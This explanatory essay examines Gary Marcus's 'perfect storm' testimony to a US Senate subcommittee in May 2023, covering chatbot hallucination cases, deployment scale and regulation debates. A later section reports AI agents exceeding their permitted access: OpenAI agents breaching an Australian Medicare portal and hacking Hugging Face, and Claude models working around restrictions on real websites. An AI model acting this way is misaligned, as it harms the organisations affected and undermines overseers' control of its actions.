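# Gary Marcus's "Perfect Storm" Warning to the US Senate, May 2023

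## What Marcus said and where the phrase came from

On 16 May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a subcommittee of the United States Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) had brought about a "perfect storm" of "corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, lack of adequate regulation ..." He said this near the end of a short opening statement, after acknowledging in the same sentence that AI also offers "unprecedented opportunities". He had used most of the same words two months earlier, in a dispute over whether AI companies should pause their work.

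### The hearing

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its senior minority member. They had called the hearing because of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. By January, more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words.

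Three witnesses spoke, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, then asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Marcus spoke last, after both companies had asked for some kind of regulation. He told the senators that the industry's preferred plan amounted to "Trust us" and asked why anyone should.

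Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) introduced him as co-author of the book *Rebooting AI*. Blumenthal described him at the hearing as well known for challenging contemporary AI. For about a decade he had written mostly on technical questions. He told the senators that he turned to policy in mid-February 2023, when Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market after the chatbot had advised a reporter to get a divorce.

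Blumenthal called the session "the first in a series of hearings", and his subcommittee held another, on principles for regulation, that July. The Senate had already held a hearing on AI before 16 May, so descriptions of Blumenthal's as its first are mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing, is dated 8 March, and a witness there discussed ChatGPT. The same committee held a second AI hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, at the same hour as Blumenthal's. Senator Alex Padilla, who went back and forth between the two that morning, joked that it was "AI day on The Hill".

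### Language models and hallucination

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text. During training, the system repeatedly predicts missing or following words, and a learning procedure adjusts its internal settings to improve the predictions. When a user types a question, the model builds a reply from words that are likely to follow. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) described ChatGPT as "simply a text generator". Venkatasubramanian (2023), the computer scientist who had discussed ChatGPT as a witness on 8 March, told the senators that nobody knows for sure how such a program arrives at its output, because programmers write the learning procedure, which then produces the program.

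Prediction of this kind can produce a fluent but false sentence, usually called a hallucination. Senator Amy Klobuchar gave an example at the hearing. Her office had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, including where voters should go instead. The draft gave the address as 1234 Elm Street, which Klobuchar called completely fake. The tweet needed an address at that point, and the model generated text in the form of one.

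Marcus uses the phrase "inherent unreliability" for errors like this because he thinks they come from how current systems work, and that a company can't get rid of them by patching one fault after another.

### The statement on paper and aloud

Marcus also gave the subcommittee a written statement, in which the perfect-storm sentence differs only in punctuation. In it he described a fake news story about extraterrestrials and complained about missing audits, but he left both passages out of his speech. When he spoke, he added the line "Democracy itself is threatened", which Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, repeated back to him during the questions. TIME magazine published the spoken version, including the added line, under the title *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, with an extra comma after "storm".

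Marcus said "lack of adequate regulation", but people often paraphrase this as "lack of regulation". Nation Thailand's *We are facing a perfect storm* quoted him correctly. Without "adequate", he would have been telling the senators that no rules applied to AI at all, which he did not believe. However, the shorter wording also comes from Marcus himself.

### The March version

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023), dated 29 March, reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Marcus also signed. When Cade Metz of The New York Times asked him about the letter,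 he said it mattered because of a "perfect storm", and gave four reasons closely resembling those he gave the Senate. VentureBeat reported the remark, and Marcus repeated it word for word the next day in a newsletter post, *The Open Letter Controversy*.

| Concerning | To The New York Times, March 2023 | To the Senate, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | corporate irresponsibility | corporate irresponsibility |
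| Spread | widespread adoption | widespread deployment |
| Rules | lack of regulation | lack of adequate regulation |
| Technology | a huge number of unknowns | inherent unreliability |

The charge against the companies did not change. The other three did, and each change alters what Marcus would have to show.

The May wording, "widespread deployment", refers to companies' decisions to make AI systems available to very many people, which a regulator can delay or forbid. "Widespread adoption" refers instead to the public's enthusiasm for chatbots, for which no one in particular is to blame. The May wording also ties the spread of AI more closely to the first condition, because the companies that Marcus called irresponsible are the ones deploying it.

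The word "adequate" makes the claim about rules weaker and much easier to defend. Montgomery pointed out at the hearing that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible for it today, whether or not it relied on an AI tool. That would be a good reply to "lack of regulation", but it doesn't rebut the later wording. Marcus could accept the point, since he named the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission as agencies that could respond in some ways. His complaint was that Congress wrote the existing laws long before this technology and that they left gaps.

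The largest change is in the last row. "Unknowns" is an admission of ignorance, and what nobody knows may turn out well or badly. "Inherent unreliability" commits Marcus to a view about why the systems fail, which later evidence can support or undermine, whereas no evidence could count against "a huge number of unknowns". "Inherent" is easy to read too broadly. Earlier in the same statement Marcus had spoken of the inherent unreliability "of current systems", and he told Blumenthal that in 20 years people would look back and laugh at how unreliable the AI of 2023 had been. He was criticising the way developers then built AI, and he expected something better to replace it.

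He had settled on the stronger diagnosis almost immediately. On the morning of the newsletter post, one day after the interview, Marcus wrote on Twitter that language models could do great social damage given "unbelievably widespread and rapid deployment", corporate irresponsibility, "the lack of regulation" and inherent unreliability. The sentence he read to the Senate combines these four conditions, nearly unchanged, with the storm image from the interview. The only new word in the conditions is "adequate".

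### What Marcus wanted from the pause letter

Many readers took the letter as a warning about superhuman machines, and several researchers criticized it on that ground. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that it fuelled hype about AI and made existing harms harder to tackle. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". She said they were about the concentration of power and damage to the supply of information, among other things.

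Marcus agreed with more of this than his signature suggested. GBH reported that he did not share other signatories' worry that machines would soon be clever enough to improve themselves, and he told Marketplace that he had signed out of concern about misinformation. In the tweet he called language models unreliable and said they were nowhere near human-level general intelligence. He used the four conditions to explain how such weak systems could still do serious harm. Three of them concern companies, users and governments, and the fourth is a complaint that the technology works badly. Bender could have accepted most of the list even though she rejected the letter.

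He supported the letter's actual request less firmly. On the day the letter appeared, Marcus wrote that he had not helped draft it, and asked how anyone could tell whether a new system was "more powerful than GPT-4" when OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design or training data. He backed the letter's spirit, which he took to be caution until people better understood the risks and benefits. In the following days he defended the halt against critics as a brief pause on "one very specific project", and stressed that the letter also asked for more safety research.

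By May he had moved further from the letter's text. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed the six-month moratorium, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He was not sure that anyone needed to stop training the next model. He wanted a moratorium on deployment until companies could offer good safety cases, meaning documented arguments, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough to release. Altman thought the letter framed the matter wrongly and preferred tests and standards to "a calendar-clock pause". Senator Cory Booker said nobody was going to pause. Marcus agreed and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

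This reading is generous, because the letter's one firm demand was a halt in training, and a critic could fairly say that Marcus signed a request he did not much want granted. But it helps explain the change from "adoption" to "deployment". Between March and May, the release of systems to the public had become what he most wanted to restrain.

### What the idiom claims

In ordinary English, a perfect storm is a bad situation caused by several harmful factors coinciding, where any one of them alone might have done limited damage. Marcus's claim is therefore about the combination. A model that invents addresses is a nuisance in a laboratory but becomes a hazard if millions of voters consult it on election day. Wide release is less worrying when the company has tested its product carefully, and a careless company is less worrying when an outside body can stop it. On this reading, Marcus did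 not have to prove that any single condition was catastrophic, but he did have to show that all four held at once. Removing any one of them would have weakened his case. He did not rank the four, so the sentence gives no guidance on which to tackle first.

The image does not fit Marcus's argument perfectly, because weather systems meet by accident, and he had said a minute or so earlier that one of his conditions was helping to produce another. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was competing over search engines with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Marcus said this had forced Alphabet "to rush out products and deemphasize safety". If he was right, the same commercial pressure lay behind both the careless conduct and the wide release, and with too few rules to check that pressure, the problem would not resolve itself.

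Blumenthal opened his round of questions by telling Marcus that the senators had met "because we do face that perfect storm". He also suggested that a bomb might be a better image for AI than Marcus's bull in a china shop. No other senator used the "perfect storm" phrase that day, and Blumenthal did not go through its four parts. He turned to hallucinations, giving drug interactions as a subject on which a wrong answer could be deeply damaging. He then asked Altman whether independent laboratories should test AI models and publish the results, like nutrition labels on food. Altman thought it was a great idea. Marcus agreed, but warned that such a label would be hard to get right without knowing what was in a model's training data. If that data included the test questions, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will handle something new.

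## Unreliable systems in very wide use

Marcus thought that two of the four conditions, inherent unreliability and widespread deployment, made each other worse.

### What "inherent" adds

Inherent unreliability, in Marcus's sense, means that a language model can answer one question correctly and a similar one wrongly, in the same confident prose. This is different from a lack of ability. A pocket calculator can't translate French, but it misleads nobody because it never produces anything that looks like French. Unreliability is also different from deliberate misuse, such as when a fraudster asks for a convincing fake invoice and receives one. When ordinary software has a bug, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it, but no line of code in ChatGPT contained the false polling address that Klobuchar's office received. That address came from the same process that produces the right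 answers.

Marcus did not always separate misuse from his other concerns. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a post he wrote just before the pause letter came out, he said his near-term worry was "Mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely deployed. He then spent much of the post on what criminals and terrorists might do with language models. But criminals benefit from models that work well, so this concern would remain, and might grow, if the errors disappeared.

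In an exchange with Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, Marcus explained why he had called the problem inherent. Altman had said that GPT-4 could refuse harmful requests, and Hirono asked him what counted as harmful. Altman listed violent content, encouragement of self-harm, and adult content. He said OpenAI did not consider all adult content harmful but refused all of it because it could not identify the harmful kind reliably enough. Hirono then asked about a viral AI-generated picture of Donald Trump under arrest.

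Marcus told her that she had identified the central scientific problem. Developers gather examples, people label them, and the system judges each new request by how closely it resembles the labelled examples. He thought this approach was too narrow because no developer could yet make a machine understand everything that "harm" covers. He suspected that doing so would take new technology.

Altman's remark about adult content supports Marcus's argument, since a company whose system could recognise harm would not need to refuse a whole category. However, the argument shows only that some gap will remain between the labelled examples and the world, not how large it is or whether other methods can narrow it. Senator Chris Coons raised one such method at the hearing, constitutional AI, in which developers give a model written principles to follow. Altman thought it extremely important to give models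 values up front, and Marcus asked for funding for this kind of research. The argument also explains dangerous advice better than it explains invented facts, which come from the word prediction itself.

### The three chatbot cases

Marcus gave the senators three examples of unreliability. The original reports confirm the main facts of each, but some are better evidence than others that the unreliability is "inherent".

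The first concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. Turley (2023) recounted in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that Eugene Volokh of UCLA had asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and had asked for at least five examples with newspaper quotations. The fourth example named Turley. It placed him at Georgetown, where he has never taught, and accused him of misconduct on a trip to Alaska that never happened. It also quoted a March 2018 Washington Post article that does not exist. The Post investigated and found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeated the accusation.

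Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) suggested that someone might have prodded the chatbot into a bad answer. Asking for five examples does push a model to fill the list. But Volokh, describing his tests in Reason, pointed out that he had asked about misconduct, not for false allegations. He added that people who don't know the quotations are fake may trust an answer because of them.

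Turley blamed biased programmers and "garbage in, garbage out". *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Lemley, 2024) gives a better explanation, that the fault lies in how language models work rather than in bad inputs. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely reported that Mark Lemley, also a law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets, but the newer ChatGPT 4.0 did not.

In late 2024, 404 Media found that ChatGPT broke when users asked about Turley. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) described himself as first defamed and then deleted. If OpenAI blocked his name to stop the false story, this was the kind of patch Marcus thought inadequate. Such a block also prevents ChatGPT from saying anything true about Turley, and it does not protect anyone else from false stories.

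In the second case, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be* (2023) printed the last conversation, including both questions that Marcus quoted to the senators. Marcus said only that the chatbot "seems to have played a role", and he was right to be cautious. The man's widow was convinced that he would have lived without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he had sometimes consulted felt the same. But his severe anxiety about the climate had begun some two years earlier, and he had gone through a crisis a year before his death, before he found the chatbot.

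Marcus described the system as an open-source language model, which is only partly correct. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), a company called Chai had built it by further training the open-source model GPT-J. One of Chai's founders said it would be wrong to blame GPT-J, because Chai had made the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging". The case is therefore weaker evidence of an inherent fault than Marcus suggested. The developers had tuned the system to please, and it almost never contradicted a man in despair. Reporters whose account is in the AI Incident Database tested the app and were not referred to a specialised service. Chai added a crisis message after the death, but this fix was also incomplete, because Vice could still get dangerous material out of the app.

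The third example came from Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. The technology critic Tristan Harris (2023) posted on Twitter the advice its chatbot, My AI, had given a tester who signed up as a 13-year-old girl. It included ways to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Senator Michael Bennet (2023) dates the post to 10 March in a letter on youth safety.

Marcus said that the company had made this system available to "millions of children". That was true when he spoke but probably not at the time of the test. Snap launched the chatbot on 27 February for paying subscribers only, warning that it was "prone to hallucination" and apologizing in advance (*Say Hi to My AI*, 2023). Snap had 3 million paying subscribers in April, when it announced that it would open My AI to all 750 million monthly users, according to ETCentric's *'My AI' Will Be Free for All as Snapchat+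 Hits 3M Paying*. By then, 90% of Americans aged 13 to 24 used Snapchat, according to Fortune (2023).

Between the two dates, Snap made the chatbot take account of a user's birth date. Snap (2023) also reported that 99.5% of the chatbot's responses conformed to the company's guidelines, which means one in 200 did not. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to the senators that June, Marcus (2023) doubted that current technology could "fully avoid such things" unless companies kept out people under a certain age.

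### How wide is too wide

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that a company could release a system to a million or ten million people, but should not release one to 100 million or a billion without outside review. Problems would then emerge while they were still small. In June he added that small research releases should need little more than registration.

He gave no rule for the range between 10 million and 100 million, and he did not derive the figures from any measured rate of harm. His threshold would also have missed Chai, the app in the second and gravest of his three examples, which had 5 million users according to Vice.

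Altman replied that models were becoming more accurate and that users were "pretty sophisticated" and knew they had to check what a model told them. But he added that people might check less as the models improved, which weakened his second point. Checking also does little to help a child who asks for advice, or a man who has come to confide in a chatbot.

Altman's most persuasive reply was about gradual release. He told Coons that OpenAI put out systems while they were still weak so that people and institutions could learn their limits, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. Snap's experience partly supports him. A tester found a serious fault within two weeks, while only subscribers had access, and the company responded before opening the chatbot to everyone. Marcus's lower thresholds also rely on learning from a limited release.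 The two men differed on how large a step a company may take before outsiders have examined the results.

To see how scale and reliability interact, suppose that a chatbot gives one harmful answer a week for every 100,000 users, and that a later version is ten times safer. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Weekly users | Harmful answers per user per week | Harmful answers per week in total |
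|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 |

In the last row, each user's risk is a tenth of what it was, but the weekly total is a fifth higher because there are twelve times as many users. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot should consider the risk per user, while a hospital or a regulator has to deal with the total. The example assumes that new users ask equally risky questions and use the system as much as existing users do. It also treats all harmful answers as equally serious and leaves out the benefits, which also grow with the number of users.

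The 1.2 billion figure is the weekly user total OpenAI gave in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, in September 2026. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, as Tech.eu reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. A billion users was the top of the range Marcus gave, and two companies have now reached it.

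### Why models still make things up

In September 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues published a mathematical account of the problem, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and cannot be worked out from other information. If the training text contains such a fact once or not at all, a model has almost nothing to learn it from. A model that learns to imitate text will therefore get some of these facts wrong.

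Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and his colleagues argued that the usual tests discourage this. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, while one that declines to answer never scores. The researchers proposed that tests penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty.

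OpenAI illustrated the point by comparing two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest.

Marcus was right that the errors come from how developers build these systems, and developers could not patch every possible error, such as every wrong birthday, one by one. But he expected a fix to require a different kind of AI, which is a much bigger change than adjusting what developers reward.

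Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses a set of questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. It is not the share of all answers that are false. A model that got 80 of 100 questions right and had a rate of 50% would have given ten wrong answers.

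In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Its late October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Such a wide spread among leading models of the same season suggests that guessing depends heavily on developers' choices. These results are consistent with the problem being "inherent" if that means present methods cannot bring the rate to zero, but they count strongly against it if it means the rate cannot fall very far.

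### Medical advice

Marcus told Blumenthal that chatbots would "hallucinate medical advice", some of it good and some bad, and asked for tight regulation. He also worried about people using them as substitute therapists. Later evidence on diagnosis differs greatly from the picture he gave. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, describes a study in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

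Marcus never compared chatbots with doctors, but the comparison matters because a patient who cannot quickly reach a physician may be better off with a system that misdiagnoses a fifth of typical emergency cases than with no advice. The system still makes those errors, and it may make more in real use, because a simulated case supplies an accurate answer to each question it asks, while a frightened person typing at home may leave out the symptom that matters. The study also measured diagnosis, so it has little bearing on the Belgian case, where the danger lay in a long and intimate conversation.

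### When the system can act

In the March post, Marcus measured how widely a company has deployed a system by "the access that the software has to the world" as well as by the number of users. At the hearing he said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a program that connected OpenAI's technology to the internet and let it write and run code. He told Blumenthal that letting a model search the web was probably fine, but that he was uneasy about letting one order equipment or chemicals.

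This concern has held up well. Programs of this kind, now usually called agents, are common, and by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. In June, one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

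In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These failures differ from hallucination because getting round a restriction takes some competence. They are closer to what Marcus described to Hirono, a system that pursues its task without understanding what would count as harm. People also made mistakes in four earlier break-ins, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Because Anthropic's incidents happened in testing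 and internal use, a rule that begins at 100 million users would not have covered them, though a rule based on access might have.

### Planning, reasoning and general AI

Marcus's remarks about what AI could do have held up less well. When he predicted that people would one day laugh at the AI of 2023, he also said it couldn't "really do planning" and its reasoning was limited. He estimated that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, was "maybe let's say" 50 years away. In the March post, he had called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to it.

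The first remark was a fair description of GPT-4, but developers overcame much of the weakness in about three years. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. That December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The task requires a long series of dependent steps. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

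Marcus's estimate of fifty years was an offhand guess, and people still disagree about what would count as general intelligence. But the estimate now looks much too long, and systems that grew out of language models have advanced much further than they should have if language models were an off-ramp. His claim about reliability does not depend on that forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's network every time, but it also guessed at 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

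## Company conduct and the missing rules

Marcus's other two conditions, corporate irresponsibility and lack of adequate regulation, concern who decides whether a system is ready for the public. In May 2023 the companies made that decision, and he thought they had strong reasons to release systems too early.

### What Marcus meant by corporate irresponsibility

Marcus never defined "corporate irresponsibility," but his examples suggest he meant companies asking for trust on safety while commercial pressure pushed them to release products quickly. He told the senators that the sums of money at stake were "mindboggling" and that "missions drift."

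Marcus's example of drift was OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". He said that seven years later it was "largely beholden to Microsoft". Altman told the senators that a nonprofit still governed the company, and that its founders had not known how important scale would be. Large models are expensive to train, so OpenAI had a good reason to want a rich partner, but Marcus was objecting to the dependence itself. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), written for a later Senate hearing, gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", with no clause about financial return.

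Marcus found a clearer test of company conduct in Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot. He told Booker that he had seen two earlier chatbots, Tay and Meta's Galactica, go wrong and be pulled by their makers. He said he would have withdrawn Sydney temporarily if he had run Microsoft, which instead limited the length of conversations. Marcus's standard is modest, because a company can meet it without foreseeing every fault, as long as it withdraws the product when a serious one appears.

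Marcus's case was weaker on the race with Alphabet. He gave no evidence in his speech about how Alphabet made its decisions, and Altman could point out that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

### The audit dispute

How fair "Trust us" was as a summary depended partly on whether anyone outside OpenAI checked its models before release. Marcus wrote in his statement that, to his knowledge, OpenAI had not submitted to independent audits. Altman testified under oath that before releasing any new system, OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". No senator asked him to name an auditor. Marcus did not challenge him, and said he was glad Altman had mentioned bringing in outsiders before release.

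Both men could be right only if they meant different things by an audit. OpenAI did use red teaming, in which people, including some from outside the company, attack a model to find its faults. An auditor normally checks a product against a stated standard and gives a verdict that the company does not control. Altman used this stricter meaning later in the hearing, when he told Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana that the law should require audits by experts "who can say the model is or isn't in compliance" with safety thresholds.

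Kennedy asked in a written follow-up which tests a model had to pass before release. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) described red teaming, advice from external experts, and an internal safety board that examined the most novel models. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as a percentage of harmful requests refused. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. His answer to that question did not mention an audit. In a later letter to him, Warren and Trahan quoted his written testimony from May as calling for "internal and external testing". On this evidence Marcus was strictly right, and Altman had overstated real outside work by calling it an audit.

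By 2026 outsiders were investigating OpenAI, and the argument had moved to the terms of the investigation. After the company's agents hacked the AI firm Hugging Face, OpenAI gave information to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to Redwood, another research group. In a letter to Altman that September, Blumenthal (2026) complained, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data from only one week. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents, made over several weeks, on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything, and called for mandatory independent auditing. These are allegations, and the letter does not contain OpenAI's answer. But they concern control over the scope of an investigation, which a company has when it invites outside help and does not have when it is audited.

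### Sincerity and incentives

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him. A few weeks later, in *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) was more guarded. He judged Altman "at least in part sincere", but argued that this made no difference. He understood from rumour that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's models and could do as it pleased with them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he wanted to make Google dance, and Marcus argued that Nadella could race even if Altman was worried.

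This is a better argument than the remarks about drifting missions because it doesn't require judging anyone's character. Even worried executives may release a product early if their backer or a rival sets the pace. It also explains why Marcus wanted rules, since replacing an executive with a more careful one would leave the pressure in place.

Two years later, Marcus changed his mind about Altman. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025). Altman had told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus objected that Altman had not disclosed an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once led. Marcus also wrote that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law while Altman was asking Congress for regulation.

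The essay focuses far more on whether Altman can be trusted than on the incentives OpenAI faces. By Marcus's own reasoning in June 2023, Altman's trustworthiness should hardly matter. A chief executive who asks for rules when senators want them, and resists them when senators don't, is behaving much as one would expect given those incentives.

### The rules Marcus wanted

Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus first proposed a safety review before wide release, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. He then asked for a nimble agency to monitor products after release, "with authority to call things back", and for public funding of research into trustworthy AI. Elsewhere in the hearing he proposed an international body to work on AI safety, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

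Marcus described the review in more detail in his written answers that June. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case. Outside experts would review it like an academic paper and could demand more data or safeguards. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. He also wanted companies to license and watermark their systems so that people could trace liability for harm. To Marcus, adequate regulation meant that outsiders could see a company's evidence and refuse or withdraw permission.

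The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug trial tests one substance against a stated illness in a known group of patients, while people ask a chatbot about anything, so reviewers cannot easily say what it should be safe for. Companies also alter their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which changes made a new product. Altman said in written answers that a completely new model went through extensive testing, while a small tweak went through only some of it. Marcus offered the FDA as "at least" part of the model and said he was no expert on agencies, so these objections are reasons to improve the design rather than abandon the idea.

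### The rival proposals

Altman's plan sounded the closest to this. He wanted an agency that would license powerful models and could revoke the licenses, but he told Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". It would apply only above a threshold, measured by the computing power used in training or, preferably, by what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents. Marcus's review depended on the number of users, so it would have covered a popular but mediocre chatbot that Altman's licensing would have ignored. It would also have missed a dangerous model with few users, which Altman's licensing would cover. The agent incidents of 2026 exposed this gap in Marcus's plan.

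Montgomery wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, with companies disclosing when people were dealing with AI and assessing its likely impact. She feared that setting up a new agency would delay action on present harms. Coons replied that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono raised a harder problem, that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules based on use work well when a bank buys software to judge loans, but the maker of a general chatbot doesn't know how it will be used until someone types a request. Marcus thought AI was too complicated and moved too fast for existing agencies to handle separately, so he wanted a Cabinet-level organization to coordinate them.

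Hawley proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company. He preferred lawsuits to regulation by an agency because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought they were too slow, since a case can take a decade or more. He also saw gaps in the law, for example where someone produces billions of pieces of misinformation and no single piece is worth a lawsuit. When Hawley asked whether he really thought courts were slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways they were.

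Hawley had the stronger argument in that exchange, because Congress has since created neither the agency nor the right to sue. Meanwhile, people are using existing laws. In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI companies under California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

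Marcus shared Hawley's fear of regulatory capture, in which rules or a regulator come to serve the companies they are meant to regulate. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus described rules that look strict but only "keep out the little players". In *Controlling AI*, he complained that Vice President Kamala Harris had met technology executives while scientists were scarcely mentioned, and he asked for independent scientists and ethicists to be included.

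His own plan is open to the same danger, because the largest companies can best afford to write safety cases. He reduced the problem by exempting small research releases from most of the process, but he did not explain how reviewers would stay independent of companies that hold the models and the data. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that "you guys will run circles around" a new agency that lacks money and scientific expertise.

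### What governments did

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that combined several of these ideas. An independent body would license advanced models, and people could sue over harm. Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI companies. Congress did not enact the framework. President Joe Biden issued an executive order that October requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

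Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". That summary is a little too broad. Senator Ted Cruz had asked him about a heavy-handed, European-style process of prior government approval, and a company can vet a system without government approval. But in 2023 Altman had asked for licenses that an agency could refuse, which are a form of prior approval.

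Senator Maria Cantwell also asked the witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to support standards for AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), three of the four executives answered yes. The fourth, Altman, said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Marcus accused Altman of "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn", which overstates his opposition. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a post in the newsletter thezvi that was also critical of the hearing as a whole, records Altman telling Senator Brian Schatz that "some policy is good" but that he had become more afraid of rules going too far. Altman had dropped his support for licensing but still generally approved of light rules.

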